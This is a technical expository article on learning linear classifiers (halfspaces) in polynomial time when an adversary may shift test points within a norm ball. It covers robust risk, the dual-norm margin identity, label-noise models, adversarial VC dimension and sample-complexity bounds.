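# Learning linear classifiers in polynomial time when test points can be shifted within a norm ball

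## The learning problem and what counts as solving it

A linear classifier, which learning theorists call a halfspace, labels points on one side of a hyperplane +1 and points on the other side −1. It outputs the sign of w·x + b, where x is a vector of d measurements, w is a vector of d weights and b is an offset. Learning a halfspace means finding w and b from labelled examples, and methods for this go back to Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958. In a harder version of the task, an adversary may shift each new point slightly after training, and the classifier must still label it correctly.

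The adversary comes from work on neural networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a trained network could misclassify images after tiny changes, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces their picture of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich after a small change to the pixels. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, list many defences proposed since then that later attacks broke, which is a good reason to want proofs. Halfspaces are the simplest class for which one can prove which robust learning problems a computer can solve quickly. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* that classifiers one step up, which use a quadratic surface instead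 of a flat one, are easy to learn from perfect labels without an adversary but intractable to learn with one that may change every coordinate slightly.

### Perturbation sets and robust risk

The perturbation set U(x) contains every point to which the adversary may move x, including x itself. Usually it is a ball of radius γ around x in some norm, and the norm decides the shape:

- The ℓ2 ball contains all points within Euclidean distance γ. In the plane it is a disc.
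- The ℓ∞ ball lets each coordinate change by up to γ independently of the others. In the plane it is a square with sides of length 2γ, parallel to the axes.
- The ℓ1 ball caps the sum of the absolute changes at γ. In the plane it is a diamond whose four corners lie straight above, below, left and right of x.

At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball (a diamond in two dimensions) fits inside the ℓ2 ball (a disc), which fits inside the ℓ∞ ball (a square). The difference looks mild in two dimensions but grows with the dimension d, because a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius γ lies at Euclidean distance γ√d from the centre. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784), that distance is 28 times the radius of the ℓ2 ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and many other texts usually use the ℓ∞ ball to model a large number of coordinate changes, each too small to notice on its own.

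A small example shows why the shape matters. Take the halfspace 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the point (3, 1), where the score is 8, with true label +1 and γ = 1.5. In the diamond the adversary does best to move to (3, −0.5), which leaves a score of 2. In the disc the worst point is (2.1, −0.2), with a score of 0.5. Both are still positive, so the label holds. In the square the adversary can go to (1.5, −0.5), the score drops to −2.5, and the classifier is wrong. (Checking corners by hand is unnecessary, since a single number, the margin, settles the question for any norm.)

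The quantity that the learner wants to make small is the robust risk. For a classifier h and a distribution D over labelled points (x, y),

R_U(h) = Pr [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. Otherwise, a point x counts against h if h mislabels it, or if h labels it correctly but the adversary can shift it to a point in U(x) where h gives the wrong label. If 3% of points fall in the first case and 5% in the second, the robust risk is 8%. Robustness alone is not enough, because a classifier that always answers +1 never changes its prediction under any shift.

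The definition assumes that the label y stays correct everywhere in U(x). Gourdeau calls this the constant-in-the-ball notion and contrasts it with an exact-in-the-ball notion, in which the classifier must match the true label of the shifted point, which may differ from y. Gourdeau proves that under the exact notion, no non-trivial class is learnable for all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit of the input. The efficient algorithms for halfspaces use the constant notion, which makes sense only while γ is smaller than the distance at which the correct label changes. For example, a few strokes turn a handwritten three into an eight, and a classifier should then change its answer.

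### The learner's task

The learner receives m independent examples (x, y) from D, which it does not know. It does know U. The training points arrive unshifted, so the learner has to work out for itself what the adversary could do to them. It must then output a classifier ĥ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

R_U(ĥ) ≤ target + ε.

This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model that Valiant introduced in 1984, with robust risk in place of ordinary error. The δ covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and the number of examples needed to make it smaller grows only with log(1/δ). The ε allows for the error that remains because the learner has finitely many examples. Unless a theorem restricts D, the guarantee must hold for every distribution that fits the assumption about labels.

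Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, up to a constant factor, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, for any perturbation sets. But their rule, in its exact form, trains one classifier on each of the 2^m subsets of a sample of m examples, which is about 10³⁰ training runs for a hundred examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gets a similar guarantee for clean labels from far fewer runs, on the order of d for halfspaces at a fixed δ. Each run still has to find the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on its part of the data, and whether a computer can do that quickly depends on the assumptions about the labels.

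### Four assumptions about the labels

Each assumption includes the one before it as a special case. The names in brackets are standard in the literature. OPT is the lowest robust risk of any halfspace.

| Labels | Assumption | OPT | Target plus ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (realizable) | Some halfspace h* has robust risk zero | 0 | ε |
| Random errors (random classification noise) | As above, but then each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2 | η | η + ε |
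| Bounded errors (Massart noise) | As above, but the flip probability η(x) may vary with the point, up to a ceiling η < 1/2 | the average of η(x) | OPT + ε, or the weaker η + ε |
| Arbitrary errors (agnostic case) | None | anything | OPT + ε |

In the clean case, a hyperplane must separate the two classes with a margin. With ℓ2 shifts of length up to γ, for instance, no point can lie closer than γ to the hyperplane, because the adversary could move it to the other side.

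When labels flip at rate η, the target is η + ε, which is the lowest achievable robust risk plus a tolerance ε. To see that the lowest achievable risk is η, consider the halfspace h* that had zero robust risk before the flips. If a label has not flipped, h* is correct on all of U(x). If it has flipped, h* is wrong at x even without a perturbation. So the robust risk of h* is exactly η. No classifier can do better, because any fixed prediction at x disagrees with the noisy label with probability at least η.

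Meeting the target also limits how often the adversary can make h disagree with the true label, which is what a user cares about. If h gives the true label throughout U(x), it errs on the noisy label with probability η. If it gives the wrong label throughout, it errs with probability 1 − η. If h gives both labels somewhere in U(x), the adversary can always cause an error. Suppose a fraction p of points fall in the last two cases. The robust risk is then at least η + (1 − 2η)p, so a classifier that achieves η + ε has p ≤ ε/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.03, the adversary can make h disagree with the true label on at most 5% of points. With η = 0.45 and the same ε, the bound is 30%, so the learner would need a much smaller ε for a useful guarantee. This is why 1/(1 − 2η) appears in running times.

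With bounded errors, OPT can be lower than the ceiling η. If half of the points never have a wrong label and the other half have one with probability 0.3, then OPT is 0.15 while η is 0.3. A learner guaranteed only to reach η + ε may therefore have twice the robust risk of the best halfspace. Arbitrary errors have no such ceiling, so the learner can only try to compete with OPT. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) point out that reaching OPT + ε is computationally intractable for ℓp balls with p ≥ 2, so they aim instead for α·OPT + ε with a factor α above 1.

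### What "polynomial time" is measured in

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. For robust halfspaces, the measures of size can include the dimension d, 1/ε, 1/γ and the bit length of the input, which is the number of binary digits needed to write it down. For clean labels, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that is polynomial in d, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the bit length, with no separate dependence on 1/γ. They note that removing the dependence on bit length would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which is a famous open problem even without an adversary. For random label errors, their bound is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η).

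An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/γ is not polynomial in the number of bits needed to write γ. Writing γ = 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about fifty bits, but the algorithm then needs about 10¹⁵ steps. The size of γ also depends on the scale of the data, and results with label errors usually assume that every point has norm at most 1. The 784-pixel image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, can have Euclidean length up to 28, so a shift of length 1.4 becomes γ = 0.05 after rescaling, and 1/γ is 20. A factor of 1/γ² = 400 in the running time is tolerable, but a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰ is far too large. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues for arbitrary errors and ℓ2 shifts takes time 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε), which is polynomial only if γ is treated as a constant.

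### Proper learners and the relaxed radius

The strength of a theorem also depends on two more distinctions. The first is between proper learners, which must return a halfspace, and improper learners, which may return any classifier. Allowing improper learners can help, and for some classes it is essential. Montasser describes very simple classes that no proper learner can learn robustly when the perturbation sets are suitably chosen. Proper learners can robustly learn halfspaces with norm-ball perturbations, but there the difficulties are computational.

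An improper learner may also return an accurate classifier that is fragile, even when every classifier it competes with is robust. The standard algorithm for learning under Gaussian inputs with arbitrary label errors fits a polynomial and outputs its sign. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out that such a function can have a large boundary, and give the sign of a product of coordinates as an example. With a hundred standard Gaussian coordinates, a shift of Euclidean length 0.01 can change that label on about 55% of points, compared with 0.8% for a single halfspace through the origin. The accuracy guarantee does not rule out such a fragile output. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) therefore takes the robustness of a proper learner as its benchmark and meets it with an improper algorithm designed for the purpose.

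Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their lower bounds only for proper learners, so an improper algorithm could in principle be faster. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three authors, left open whether improper learners can be faster.

The second distinction concerns the radius. A full-radius guarantee compares like with like: the learner's output faces shifts of size γ, and so do the halfspaces it competes with. A relaxed-radius guarantee lets the output face only shifts of size (1 − ν)γ, for some ν between 0 and 1, while the competitors still face γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues combine this with the error factor α, so that their goal reads

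R_(1−ν)γ(ĥ) ≤ α·OPT_γ + ε,

where the subscripts give the radius. Suppose γ = 0.1, ν = 0.1, α = 1.1, ε = 0.01 and the best halfspace has robust risk 5% at radius 0.1. The learner then promises at most 6.5%, but only against shifts up to 0.09.

Running the algorithm with a larger γ recovers the lost radius. For robustness at radius 0.1 with ν = 0.1, the algorithm needs γ = 0.111. OPT is then the risk of the best halfspace at 0.111, which may be higher, and the halfspace required by the clean-label assumption may not exist at that radius. Montasser describes the same trade-off as "tolerance", where the adversary has radius r and the learner competes with the best classifier at (1 + a)r. A tolerance of a = 1/9 is equivalent to ν = 0.1.

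Checking the proofs is useful because the radius they cover can be smaller than the one in the definition of success. Montasser and colleagues define success under random label errors at the full radius γ, and their main theorem refers to that definition. But they prove a relaxed-radius result, which is still strong. It gives robustness at γ/2, and they remark that the method extends to (1 − c)γ for any constant c > 0.

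### Perturbed test points and corrupted training data

Much of the literature uses "robust learning" for a different problem, in which the adversary tampers with the training data but not the test points. Gourdeau uses the security terms, calling an attack at test time an evasion attack and one at training time a poisoning attack.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem. The inputs are uniform on the hypercube, the set of vectors whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1. An adversary may replace a fraction η of the training examples, both points and labels, with arbitrary ones. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and returns a halfspace with error at most η^O(1) + ε on clean, unshifted test points.

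A guarantee of this type does not protect against shifts at test time. Suppose the true label is the majority sign of 101 coordinates and the learner recovers that rule perfectly from corrupted data. Its ordinary error is zero, but on about 16% of the points of the hypercube the vote is 51 to 50, so an adversary who can flip one coordinate of the test point can change the answer. The two problems overlap a little, because the label errors in the table above also affect the training data, but in that setting the training points themselves are unaltered and the shifts happen only at test time.

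## Turning the adversary into a margin

Computing robust risk directly from its definition would require checking every point of U(x), and a norm ball contains infinitely many. For a halfspace, a single subtraction gives the same answer, because the worst shift in the ball lowers the score by an amount that depends only on w and γ.

### The identity and its proof

Take a labelled point (x, y) and a halfspace with weights w and offset b. The product y(w·x + b) is positive when the halfspace labels x correctly. A shift δ changes it to

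y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The adversary controls only the last term and wants it as small as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ γ. Its minimum follows in three steps:

1. If δ lies in the ball, so does −δ. The smallest value of y(w·δ) is therefore minus the largest value of w·δ, whether y is +1 or −1.
2. Every δ in the ball equals γu for some u of norm at most 1, so the largest value of w·δ is γ times the largest value of w·u.
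3. The largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm ‖w‖*.

Hence

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖*.

Some δ in the ball attains this minimum, so the halfspace is correct on the whole ball exactly when the right-hand side is positive. Dividing by ‖w‖* gives the condition

y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖* > γ.

The left-hand side is the margin. For a correctly labelled point, it is the size of the smallest shift that moves the point onto the hyperplane. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) gives this interpretation for the ℓ2 case.

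The offset b does not change, since δ multiplies only w. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same derivation with b included. Many papers instead replace b with the weight on an extra coordinate of x that always equals 1. The dual norm must leave that weight out, because the adversary cannot change a constant. For the halfspace 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (3, 1) has score 8 and ℓ2 margin 8/5 = 1.6. Including the offset in the norm as a third weight gives 8/√50 ≈ 1.13, which understates the margin.

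Papers differ on how to treat a point whose margin is exactly γ, which the adversary can push onto the hyperplane but not across it. Montasser and colleagues count it as an error. Diakonikolas and colleagues label points on the hyperplane +1, so they count it as an error only if its label y is −1. The difference matters only for distributions that put positive probability on such points.

### The worst shift in each norm

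| Adversary's ball | Dual norm of w | Worst shift when y = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ | distance γ straight against w: δ = −γw/‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights ‖w‖₁ | every coordinate by γ, against the sign of its weight: δᵢ = −γ·sign(wᵢ) |
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight ‖w‖∞ | the whole γ on the coordinate with the largest weight, against its sign |

When y = −1, the signs reverse. For the ℓp balls in between, Diakonikolas and colleagues scale w so that ‖w‖_q = 1 and move coordinate i by γ|wᵢ|^(q−1), again against the label. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖_p, shows that no shift in the ball lowers y(w·x) by more. For y = −1, their printed proof subtracts this vector where it should add it. As p falls towards 1, q grows and the shift concentrates increasingly on the coordinate with the largest weight.

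*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) credits the ℓ∞ shift to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it to attack neural networks.

The weight vector of the halfspace 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has dual norm 4 for ℓ1 shifts, 5 for ℓ2 and 7 for ℓ∞. The margins at the point (3, 1) are therefore 2, 1.6 and 1.14. Only the ℓ∞ margin is below γ = 1.5, which matches the result of the earlier search for the worst point in each ball.

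### How the norm changes the right answer

Consider a data set of two points, (3, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1, and halfspaces with b = 0. By symmetry both points have the same margin, so one number per norm describes each halfspace:

| w | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.162 | 2.5 | 3.333 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2.828 | 2 | 4 |

At ℓ∞ radius 2.8, only w = (1, 0) still classifies the point (3, 1) correctly under every allowed shift. The adversary can move the point to (0.2, −1.8), where w = (3, 1) gives a score of −1.2 and w = (1, 0) gives 0.2. At ℓ2 radius 3.1, only w = (3, 1) does. Against w = (1, 0), the adversary can move the point to the wrong side, at (−0.1, 1). Against w = (3, 1), it can lower the score from 10 to no less than 0.2.

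The difference comes from the second coordinate, which is informative but has a value of only 1. Giving it a weight t, so that w = (1, t), raises the score by t before any shift. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift that coordinate by the full 2.8 while also shifting the first, so the weight lets it lower the score by an extra 2.8t, and t = 0 is better. An ℓ2 adversary at its limit can shift the second coordinate more only by shifting the first one less. For small t, the weight therefore lets it lower the score by only about γt²/2 more, well below the gain of t.

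Each row of the table is the best possible halfspace in one column, so which halfspace is most robust depends on the norm. The largest margin any halfspace can have is half the distance between the two points in the adversary's norm, which is 3.162 for ℓ2, 3 for ℓ∞ and 4 for ℓ1. At that radius the adversary can move both points to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of the two labels wrong.

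### Robust learning as margin learning

Montasser and colleagues state the identity as a lemma about errors: the adversary can make the halfspace err on (x, y) exactly when the margin is at most γ. Taking probabilities on both sides gives, apart from ties,

R_U(h) = Pr [ y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖* ≤ γ ].

Diakonikolas and colleagues state the same equality for ℓp balls as Fact 1. Both papers take b = 0. The equality holds for each halfspace separately and for every distribution, so algorithms and hardness results transfer in both directions between robust learning and learning with a margin. This is very useful because learning theorists had studied halfspaces with an ℓ2 margin since at least 2000, without considering an adversary. The equality also covers the relaxed radius, since robustness at radius (1 − ν)γ means having a margin above (1 − ν)γ.

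Algorithms usually search over all w with ‖w‖* ≤ 1 rather than ‖w‖* = 1, because the solid ball is convex and its surface is not. This does no harm, because if y(w·x + b) > γ and ‖w‖* is below 1, dividing w and b by ‖w‖* raises the margin.

The margin form lets us compute the robust error of a given halfspace on a data set exactly, without running an attack. The calculation takes one dot product per point and one norm of the weight vector. Sorting the margins then gives the error at every radius. If five points have margins −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4, the robust error is 20% at radius 0, 40% at radius 0.5 and 60% at radius 1.

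The adversary drops out of training as well. A loss that falls as the score rises is largest where the score is smallest, so the worst-case logistic loss of a point under ℓ∞ shifts is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + γ‖w‖₁)),

as Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it. The expression is convex in w, so the learner faces an ordinary minimisation problem and not a game against an opponent. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the same simplification for other ℓp balls. The connection between norms and robustness is older than adversarial examples: Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that support vector machines with a penalty on the size of w are equivalent to a robust optimisation problem.

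Training can be slow even when the formula is convex. Feng and Paudice prove that for every radius and every number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss of gradient descent with a constant step size, after that many steps, exceeds the lowest possible loss by a constant that depends only on the radius.

### Why this needs a linear classifier

Shifting a test point x by δ changes a halfspace's score by w·δ, regardless of x. For a nonlinear classifier, the effect of δ depends on x, and the adversary's best direction can change as the point moves.

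*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short example of how bad this can get. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), a standard unit of neural networks. The example assigns each vertex i of a graph a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Two ReLUs compute each |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so a network with one hidden layer computes the sum. The sum is convex in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger sum never lowers the total. The maximum therefore lies at a corner of the cube, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1. A corner splits the vertices into two groups by their value, and the sum counts the edges between the groups.

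The cube is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre. A fast algorithm for finding the worst shift for such a network would therefore solve Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For a triangle, the maximum is 2 edges. At the centre of the cube, the sum is 0 and has no gradient that the attacker could use to choose a direction.

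Soltanalian shows, using a related construction from logical formulas, that such constructions still work when a little noise is added to the weights. If an exact method ran in expected polynomial time on every noisy network, all NP problems could be solved by a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone believes possible. The theorem concerns the worst choice of network before noise is added, though, so trained networks may be easier.

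The exact radius that a halfspace withstands at a point can be computed with one division. For a ReLU network, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) finds this radius by solving an optimisation problem with a binary variable for every ReLU, once for each wrong class. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a point is NP-complete in general, and that methods that always reach an answer need exponential time in the worst case.

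Practitioners approximate the worst shift instead. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves each coordinate by γ in the direction that raises the loss, which is exactly the worst ℓ∞ shift for a halfspace. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. For a smooth loss, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives a dual-norm formula with the gradient in place of w, but the formula's error is guaranteed to be small relative to the radius only as the radius shrinks to zero. At a fixed radius, a stronger attack may succeed where another fails, so the measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true robust error.

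The formula can fail even for classifiers that are linear in transformed inputs. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that for a score w·φ(x), with φ a fixed non-linear map, nobody knows how to compute the worst case without further assumptions about φ. The map turns the ball around x into a curved set, and the dual-norm formula applies only to balls.

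### Converting a radius from one norm to another

In d dimensions every shift satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are at ℓ2 distance γ√d from its center, which attains the upper limit, so a classifier that is robust at ℓ2 radius r is guaranteed to be robust only up to ℓ∞ radius r/√d. For an image with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.4 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. Conversely, robustness at ℓ∞ radius r implies robustness at ℓ2 radius r.

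These are worst cases over all classifiers. For a known halfspace, the ratio of the ℓ2 margin to the ℓ∞ margin is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which equals √k if w has k non-zero weights of equal size. The ℓ∞ margin is therefore 28 times smaller than the ℓ2 margin if the halfspace spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels, but only 2 times smaller if it does so over four.

A learner who does not yet have w must assume the worst case when converting between norms, so conversion is a poor substitute for an algorithm built for the right norm. Suppose some halfspace on 784 pixels is robust at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, but the learner has only an ℓ2 algorithm. That halfspace must have an ℓ2 margin of at least 0.1. If the algorithm finds a halfspace with an ℓ2 margin of 0.1, its guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only 0.1/28, or about 0.0036.

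### Training in the wrong norm

The loss can be large on actual data too. Take a point whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 400 coordinates are 0.1, with label +1, and its negation, with label −1. The best halfspace for ℓ2 shifts has w equal to the positive point. It uses all 401 coordinates and withstands ℓ2 radius 2.24, but only ℓ∞ radius 0.12. The halfspace that uses only the first coordinate withstands ℓ∞ radius 1, so training for ℓ2 shifts loses almost 90% of the available ℓ∞ radius.

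The optimiser can also determine this choice by accident. Faghri and colleagues show that on linearly separable data, training without an adversary still leads to the most robust halfspace in some norm. With an exponential loss and suitably small steps, gradient descent leads to the most robust halfspace for ℓ2 shifts. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, does so for ℓ∞, and sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, does so for ℓ1. The result leaves out the offset b. One can check it by hand on the two points (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The gradient always points along (3, 1), so from a start at zero the three methods move along (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively, which are the three rows of the table above.

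Putting the adversary into the loss only partly corrects this bias. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss with very small steps approaches the halfspace of smallest ℓ2 norm among those that classify the shifted training points correctly with a score of at least 1. Feng and Paudice prove the corresponding result for any constant step size with ℓ∞ shifts. On the two points, training at ℓ∞ radius 0.5 leads to w = (5, 1), which has an ℓ∞ margin of 2.67, although 3 is possible. Training at radius 1 or above leads to (1, 0), the right answer. This fits a general result, also proved by Tsilivis and colleagues, that the choice of optimiser no longer matters at the largest radius the data allow.

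At smaller radii, the mismatch shows up on new data. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the difference between robust training error and robust test error. An ℓ∞ adversary adds a term to this bound, which includes a factor of √d if the learner limits the ℓ2 norm of w but not if it limits the ℓ1 norm. They also trained halfspaces on synthetic data in which the true weights and the inputs each had about 512 non-zero entries. Gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an adversary, but coordinate descent did better under ℓ∞ shifts, by more than 20 percentage points when training data were scarce. Their bounds had predicted roughly equal performance here, so the theory explains only part of the effect.

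The dual norm is always the right one for measuring robustness, but the best norm to limit when learning from a small sample also depends on the data. For example, if the true weight vector w is spread over many coordinates and each input has few non-zero entries, the same analysis favours an ℓ2 limit even against an ℓ∞ adversary, because the ℓ1 norm of w is then so large that limiting it hardly constrains the learner.

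## How much data is needed, and how to check the result

The margins let a learner compute a halfspace's robust error on the training examples exactly, but a low training error may be luck, because one of the infinitely many halfspaces will fit almost any small sample. The learner needs enough examples that the robust error on the sample is close to the robust risk for every halfspace at once. The number of examples required depends on how flexible the class of halfspaces is, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

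### The VC dimension with an adversary

A class of classifiers shatters a set of n points if it can label them in all 2^n ways, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Halfspaces in the plane shatter any three points that are not on one line, but they shatter no set of four. For example, no line separates two diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other two. In d dimensions, halfspaces have VC dimension d + 1.

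*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extends the definition by giving classifiers a third output, "always wrong". The modified classifier outputs +1 at x if the original gives +1 on all of U(x), and −1 if it gives −1 on all of U(x). If the original gives both labels in U(x), the adversary can produce whichever is incorrect, so the output is "always wrong". The ordinary error rate of the modified classifier equals the robust risk of the original, so the standard theory applies again.

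With three outputs, the thing to count is errors and not labellings. Fix n points together with their labels, and record for each halfspace which of the points it gets wrong under attack. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest n for which some n labelled points allow all 2^n such error patterns. For halfspaces and norm balls, Cullina and colleagues prove that it is d + 1, the same as without an adversary. (It is smaller if the adversary can move points without limit in some directions.)

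### Why the dimension stays at d + 1

The dimension is at least d + 1. If every point has the label +1, a halfspace is robustly correct at x exactly when w·x + b > γ‖w‖\*, which is the condition for the ordinary halfspace with offset b − γ‖w‖\* to label x as +1. The adversary only changes the offset, so any d + 1 points that halfspaces shatter without an adversary are also shattered with one.

Cullina and colleagues use a different construction, with points three radii apart and any labels, but it needs a correction. For ℓ∞ shifts of size 1 and the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), no halfspace separates the first point from the other two with a margin above 0.75, which is smaller than the shift. Their theorem still holds because the argument with equal labels doesn't require the points to be any particular distance apart.

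For the upper bound, take any n labelled points with n ≥ d + 2. The proof finds an error pattern that no halfspace produces:

1. Scale each halfspace so that ‖w‖\* = 1. Its margin at point i is then mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), and it is robustly correct there exactly when mᵢ > γ.
2. The vector m = (m₁, …, mₙ) is a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b. All such vectors therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1, which is less than n.
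3. Some non-zero vector v is orthogonal to that subspace, so Σvᵢmᵢ = 0 for every halfspace. The same is true of −v, so we can choose the sign that makes the entries of v sum to at least zero. At least one entry is then positive.
4. Suppose that some halfspace is robustly correct exactly at the points where vᵢ is positive. At those points mᵢ − γ is positive too. At all other points, mᵢ − γ and vᵢ are both zero or negative. Every product vᵢ(mᵢ − γ) is therefore at least zero and at least one is positive, so Σvᵢ(mᵢ − γ) > 0.
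5. But Σvᵢ(mᵢ − γ) = Σvᵢmᵢ − γΣvᵢ = −γΣvᵢ ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

No halfspace produces this pattern, so no set of d + 2 points is shattered. A constant classifier has w = 0 and so cannot be scaled, but the same argument works with γ replaced by 0.

The choice of sign in step 3 is the only place where the adversary matters. Take the points 0, 10 and 20 on a line, with labels +1, −1 and +1. Here v = (1, 2, 1), and the proof correctly shows that no halfspace is robustly right at all three points. Using −v instead would lead to the claim that no halfspace is wrong at all three, which is true without an adversary but fails when γ = 6. In that case, the halfspace that assigns +1 above 15 mislabels the point 0, and the adversary can push 10 and 20 across the threshold so that they are mislabeled too.

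In the proof, a margin of exactly γ counts as an error. Cullina and colleagues give a second proof, which also covers halfspaces that label points on the hyperplane.

For other classes, the adversary can raise the VC dimension. One example is the class of classifiers that answer +1 at a single point of the integer grid and −1 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier in it labels two points +1. Suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1, and there are d points labelled −1, where point i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 elsewhere. If the coordinates of the classifier's positive point are all 0 or 1, the adversary can reach it from point i exactly when its coordinate i is 0. Varying the positive point therefore produces all 2^d error patterns, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

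The result also depends on the definition of robustness. Gourdeau proves that, under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the number of examples needed on the hypercube must grow exponentially with the number of bits the adversary may flip. The proof uses monotone conjunctions, which output +1 when all of a chosen set of bits are 1. Monotone conjunctions are a special case of halfspaces, so the lower bound also applies to halfspaces.

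### From the dimension to a number of examples

Let D = d + 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension D has at most (em/D)^D error patterns on m ≥ D points, which is far below 2^m for large m. Having fewer patterns limits the chance that some classifier in the class does well on the sample but poorly on new points.

With clean labels, the learner picks a halfspace with no robust errors on the sample. The danger is that some halfspace looks perfect there but has robust risk above ε. A standard bound puts the probability of this at no more than

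2 · (2em/D)^D · 2^(−εm/2).

For d = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression falls below δ at about 46,000 examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d and slightly faster than 1/ε.

With arbitrary labels, every halfspace may make errors, so the learner picks the one with the fewest robust errors on the sample. If sample error and true risk differ by at most ε/2 for every halfspace, then its risk is at most its sample error plus ε/2. Its sample error is no higher than that of the best halfspace, which is at most OPT + ε/2. Together this gives OPT + ε. The classical bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis says that a difference above t occurs for some halfspace with probability at most

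4 · (2em/D)^D · exp(−mt²/8).

Setting t = ε/2 in the same example gives about 18 million examples.

Much of that number comes from loose constants. Montasser and colleagues state the requirement as order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which in this example is about 41,000 times an unspecified constant. The dependence on ε is real, though. Halving ε roughly doubles the requirement for clean labels but quadruples it for arbitrary ones. The bound for arbitrary labels also covers random and bounded label errors. These bounds do not provide a way to find the halfspace with the fewest robust errors, which can be very hard.

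### Bounds that use the margin instead of the dimension

For data with very many coordinates, a bound proportional to d is not much use. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid it by relaxing the radius to (1 − ν)γ. If every input has ℓp norm at most 1, their learner for arbitrary labels needs

- order p/(ε²ν²γ²) examples for ℓp shifts with p at least 2 and finite,
- order log d/(ε²ν²γ²) examples for ℓ∞ shifts.

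The bound for finite p does not contain d. The learner fits the sample at radius (1 − ν/2)γ, which leaves a buffer of νγ/2 between the training radius and the guaranteed radius. Small differences between halfspaces do not move any margin across that buffer, so the learner only has to distinguish halfspaces whose margins differ noticeably. The number of such halfspaces depends mainly on ν and γ.

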